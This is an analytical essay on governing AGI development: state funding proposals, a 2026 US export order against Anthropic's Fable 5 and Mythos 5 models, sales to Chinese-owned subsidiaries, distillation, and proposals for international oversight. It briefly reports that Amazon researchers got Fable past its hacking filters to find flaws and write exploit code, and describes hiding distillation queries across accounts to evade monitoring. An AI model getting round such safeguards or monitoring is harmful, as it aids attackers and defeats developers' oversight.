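Forethought admits that its project would bring AGI sooner. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses at dangerous moments. The author would "gladly trade" time before AGI for more control over its development. This trade makes sense only if the project gains that lead and its members then agree to slow down. If China responded by spending more, the dangers would arrive sooner and the members would have no extra time to deal with them.

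One LessWrong reader suggested that governments could buy only existing shares on the stock market. The money would then go to the previous owners, not the company. Heavy buying could still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. But the purchases would not pay for compute, which was the reason for approaching governments.

Bostrom told a reader who wanted AGI development to stop altogether that his model would presumably not be right for that purpose. He was comparing ways of governing AGI if somebody builds it, and his paper does not discuss whether anybody should build it.

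### Why this is not a bidding war

A seller that runs a bidding war keeps the money that frightened buyers pay. If the buyers own the seller, they get some of it back. In the earlier two-state example, the United States and China each paid the seller 3 and gained nothing. If they had owned the project equally and it had cost 2 to run, they would have divided the remaining 4, and each would have lost 1 instead of 3. The owners would therefore gain nothing overall by frightening one another into paying more, although they could still overcharge outsiders.

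The terms would also be public, so each state would know what its rivals could buy and on what conditions. Intelsat published its rules and charged everyone the same rate, and all buyers of a listed share can see its price. Members would oversee the work through votes or a board instead of leaving the decisions to a seller.

A government that declined to buy shares in AGI Corp would miss the profits, but nobody would threaten to arm its enemy in response. Forethought's project is harsher. A country that refused to pay but stopped training frontier models would still receive some free equity, though it could not buy the best chips. If it kept training them without permission, members would cut it off from all trade in AI. A country could therefore avoid the heaviest penalty without paying, but that might be little help to China, which has its own AI industry.

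Threats might also help to set up the project. Forethought suggests that America's allies could press the US to share AGI by refusing to supply it with chipmaking machines or threatening to supply them to China.

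## 2026: governments begin to decide who may buy

When OpenAI's leaders discussed selling AGI to world powers in 2017, they talked as though they would choose the buyers. American export law already gave officials ways to interfere, but nobody had yet used it to block foreigners' access to an advanced AI model. The US Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

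### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system, which is better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable went to the public with filters that block most hacking-related requests. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify several software flaws despite the filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

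After learning of Amazon's report, the government sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 pm that Friday. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's legal analysis *License to model* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

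The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain activity, without writing a general rule. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered all foreigners worldwide.

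Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was the power to impose interim controls under the 2018 law on emerging technologies, which might also have stopped OpenAI from delivering AGI to China. The other was a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Export law mostly concerns goods, software and technical information transferred to foreigners, but a Fable user receives only answers, and the model weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. The department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no "commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that officials had asked Congress for a new law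 on remote access to chips, apparently because they thought they needed one. Selling a model's answers is not identical to renting out computing power, because an answer can contain technical information. But the regulation on military intelligence seems a poor basis for cutting off every foreign office worker.

Within a week, members of Congress questioned the new use of export law in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its own case produced no ruling on whether the order was legal.

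### What foreign customers lost

The order applied to allies and enemies alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government, alleging that cutting off its Canadian teams had significantly harmed its business.

At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron raised the matter over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, he argued, American AI companies would suffer as well as the foreign economies that rely on their products. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports the remark and advises companies to weigh a model's legal risks as carefully as its abilities.

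Macron's warning bears directly on what a developer can charge a state. After June 2026, a buyer had to allow for the risk that the US government, as well as the seller, might cut off its access. Anthropic could offer a foreign ministry a refund or a penalty clause, but could not promise that the US government would leave the service running.

A state that wanted to avoid this risk had few alternatives. According to Mondaq, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and nobody can switch off a copy that a government has downloaded. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators later judged comparable to an American model about six months older. A government willing to accept that lag could use a model that Washington could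 not switch off, though it would need its own chips and would have to trust a Chinese developer.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic spent the next two weeks trying to show that the danger was small. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If those tests were sound, keeping foreigners from Fable did not keep this ability from China. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute, but government researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

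Anthropic also trained a new filter, which in more than 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon had used, but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos again. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Approval came with conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The department also kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

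Some of those commitments nearly reverse the countries plan, in which states would have paid for the compute. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models, its technical staff's time and "a significant compute allocation" for official testing and research. It described these promises as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, and nobody has published evidence that officials demanded the compute in exchange for anything. But Anthropic was supplying the government with both compute and access while the government decided whether the company could sell to anyone else.

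OpenAI came under similar pressure without receiving an order. At the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the administration had approved, then opened it to everyone on 9 July. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences. HSF Kramer doubts that a scheme is truly voluntary when officials can impose export controls on a company ten days later. Anthropic had shown Fable to the government in advance, but the model was still placed under export controls.

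### The sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

While Washington was restricting new models, OpenAI and Google were selling AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed the sales in a Financial Times investigation, which Constantin (2026) summarised on 10 July in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names firms that it accuses of ties to China's military.

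The sales were legal because being on the list does not by itself bar a firm from buying from American companies. US rules tightly controlled exports of AI chips but did not cover most use of models over the internet, and they depended more on where a customer was than on who owned it. A subsidiary registered in Singapore could therefore buy what its parent could not buy in China. No general rule kept an Alibaba office in Singapore from using OpenAI's models, although a Canadian lawyer had been unable to use Fable for 18 days in June.

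The sales worried officials mainly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model can gain much of the stronger model's skill at the kinds of task in the questions, even without access to the stronger model's weights. If each answer cost two cents, ten million would cost $200,000, far less than the research behind the stronger model.

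Distillation weakens one of the main advantages of selling access over the internet, the developer's ability to end it. A buyer that has distilled a model can keep a weaker version on its own computers after losing its account. A state could do the same, and could buy access through a company so that the developer never knew. Monitoring helps only if the developer can recognise the questions used for distillation, and a careful buyer can spread them among many accounts and mix them with ordinary work.

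OpenAI and Google gave different defences. According to JawaPos' *OpenAI dan Google Jual Model AI ke Afiliasi Raksasa Teknologi Tiongkok* (2026), an Indonesian account of the investigation, OpenAI does not offer its services in China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use them in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for distillation. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not determine access and that it would rather have the world use AI shaped by democratic values than AI controlled by authoritarian governments. It had nevertheless cut off users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google said that its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and that technically skilled users could easily get round geographic limits.

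Google's point is correct, but it supports checking who owns a customer more than it supports selling to a listed company's subsidiary. OpenAI's argument is stronger. A Chinese company that cannot buy American AI will use a Chinese model, and OpenAI will lose the income and the chance to see what the company is doing. However, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that companies headquartered in China should not get leading models, no matter where they operate.

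Anthropic already followed a rule close to McGuire's. It barred Chinese companies and the foreign companies they owned, wherever they were located. But Chinese companies were getting around the rule through loopholes, several of which Anthropic closed the week before the Financial Times published its findings.

Later that month the White House accused Moonshot of using outputs from Fable to train Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July. That is little time to affect a whole model, but a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, so the accusation could still be true. If it is, Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers failed within weeks. Most developers'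 terms forbid distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, though legal experts told *Fortune* that the law was unclear.

### The bills and the November rule

A House bill from April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), would have the government identify and punish foreigners who copy closed American models. The bill covers people who query a model to build a competitor while evading the owner's access controls (LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*). A Singapore subsidiary that bought access openly might therefore not be covered, at least until it broke the seller's rules. In August four senators, two from each party, introduced the similar BLADE Act, which would require the executive branch to name the foreign organisations behind large-scale distillation (Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026)).

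Neither bill would simply forbid sales to Chinese-owned companies. Officials could forbid sales to a company by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By mid-October they had not listed any Chinese AI developer for distillation, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that American developers were relying on technical defences instead. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

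A binding rule came in November, but it covered chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips that they could not legally import, using data centres abroad. The new rule requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for certain American-linked companies. It restored a licence requirement for the UAE four months after Washington had relaxed one, but exempted deals between approved companies.

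The November rule is aimed at renting chips to train a model, which is different from paying for answers from a model that OpenAI runs. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access". An Alibaba subsidiary might therefore struggle to rent chips to train its own model in Singapore but still be free to buy answers from an American model.

The same rule formally deleted the Biden administration's licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials had stopped enforcing the requirement in May 2025. Without it, a developer has less published law to consult on whether it may place a new model's weights in a foreign data centre, and must worry more about a private letter like the one Anthropic received.

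Singapore, which needed American technology for its companies, was now bargaining with Washington as well as with the sellers. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the country's ministries said they were talking to the US authorities about the rule and exploring how Singapore companies could get "trusted access" to advanced computing.

### Altman's forum

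On 1 July, the day Fable returned, Altman proposed in the Financial Times that governments should take over decisions like these. He wanted a US-led international forum to set safety standards and commission independent studies of models' capabilities. Countries would join by accepting common rules, and AI companies on their territory would undergo regular inspections. Access to the strongest models would depend on compliance. The fullest summary of the proposal is InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026), in Ukrainian.

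Altman compared the forum with the bodies that oversee aviation safety and global finance, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Cold War rivals set up together. He also wrote that citizens and their elected representatives should make the main decisions about AI, rather than a few companies in San Francisco, including his own.

A country would therefore get access in exchange for obeying rules. Rivalry might still push countries to join, because a state that stayed out could fall behind neighbours with the best models. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Clark saw in the countries plan, except that if two hostile states both accept inspections, each gains some protection from accidents and misuse in the other.

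OpenAI would gain too. It could sell to every member with less fear of a sudden ban, and a large company can afford inspections more easily than a small competitor. Under Altman's proposal, the United States would also lead the body, and OpenAI already knows the officials there. China would be unlikely to accept an American-led body that decides who gets the best AI.

The threat of exclusion would be strong only while members had much better models than outsiders could download. Chinese open models are a few months behind, so a country excluded for breaking the rules would still have advanced AI that was only a few months older. The US government would also have to accept limits. In June it cut off the whole world with one letter, but under Altman's proposal it would have to explain such a decision to other governments or share the power to make it. InternetUA doubts that it would agree.

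### A 5% stake for the US government

The next day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was holding early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. Altman and other executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta should also contribute 5%, and that a public fund should hold the shares. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan was still a concept and would need an act of Congress.

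OpenAI had proposed a similar fund in April to share the profits of AI with the public. OpenAI's stake would initially be worth roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans, and if the fund paid out 4% a year, each would receive about $5 annually. The payments would matter only if OpenAI became many times more valuable or if the other companies joined.

UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), another Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI made the offer partly to win the administration's support. The timing supports this, since the talks became public only a week after the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Trump had spoken favourably of public stakes in AI companies, and his administration had already taken shares in the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials in return for federal help.

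| | Countries plan, 2017 | Altman's forum | The 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gives | Money | Obedience to safety rules, and inspections of its companies | No payment reported; OpenAI reportedly hoped for political support |
| What the state gets | A claim on future AGI | Access to the strongest models | Shares worth about $42.6 billion, or the income from them |
| What OpenAI gets | Money for compute | A more predictable foreign market | A government that profits when OpenAI does |
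| Who sets the terms | OpenAI and the buyers; never settled | Member governments, led by the United States | Congress, after talks with the companies |

A government that owned part of OpenAI would have mixed motives when it regulated the company. A ban that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion, and its critics could say that every citizen was paying for it. If the fund owned equal shares of all the leading American developers, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still gain from letting the whole industry sell more.

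The stake would not give the government any right to use OpenAI's models, but the government hardly needs one because American officials have other ways to obtain access. HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would let federal agencies put any AI they buy to any lawful use, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses.

### Oversight by more than one government

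In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he would give his technology up to the government. He said he would give it "to the right combination of governments". When the interviewer pressed him on whether he meant handing over the company, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would take years to arrange. He feared that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

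That fear was easy to understand, because Amodei's company had lost its best model to an order from one government and was suing the Pentagon. It also fits his objection to the countries plan, because Russia and China would have no place in a group of elected governments. But Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, points out that Amodei expects enormously powerful AI as early as 2027. If both of his estimates are right, the technology will arrive before governments are ready to oversee it. His version would also give no oversight role to non-democratic shareholders, such as the Qatari and Emirati funds that own part of Anthropic.

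Neither proposal includes an agreement with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested a joint protocol for assessing the risks of AI models, according to Baker McKenzie's *A shifting AI policy landscape*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported results concerned safety and human control, so they gave American companies no new permission to sell to China. Baker McKenzie also relays a prediction that Beijing will continue to publish good models but keep its best ones at home. In that case, foreign governments would need permission from Washington or Beijing to use the most advanced AI.

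### Whether developers still need states' money

In 2017 OpenAI did not know how it would fund itself after 2018. The leading developers of 2026 have many more sources of funding. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing.

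The need for money has grown even faster. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The share sale would cover about 9% of that. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would take about 13 years to pay off the commitments, even if it spent every dollar of revenue on them. Anthropic expects to grow, and the payments are spread over many years, but it will probably have to raise more money from investors. Some of the richest investors are states.

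Governments fund AI developers in several ways, which makes their total contribution hard to measure. Some direct purchases are tiny. The US State Department awarded Anthropic $18,960 in 2026, according to Legis1, while the company's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. The Pentagon's earlier contract was much larger. Sovereign wealth funds contribute far more than most ministries, but they invest alongside private funds. The Qatari and Emirati funds supplied only part of the $43 billion raised in the two Anthropic rounds they joined. Since November, state funds have also been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange. Other state money pays for data centres that developers rent and never appears in the developers' accounts as investment.

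Private investors and ordinary customers therefore seem to provide most of the money, and no developer needs to auction AGI to survive. Governments' power to permit sales matters more than their spending. At the rate of revenue it reported in May, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion during the 18 days that Fable was unavailable. Fable and Mythos would have earned only part of that, and some customers switched to older Anthropic models, so the loss was smaller. But even 1% of $2.3 billion is more than 1,000 times what the State Department paid.
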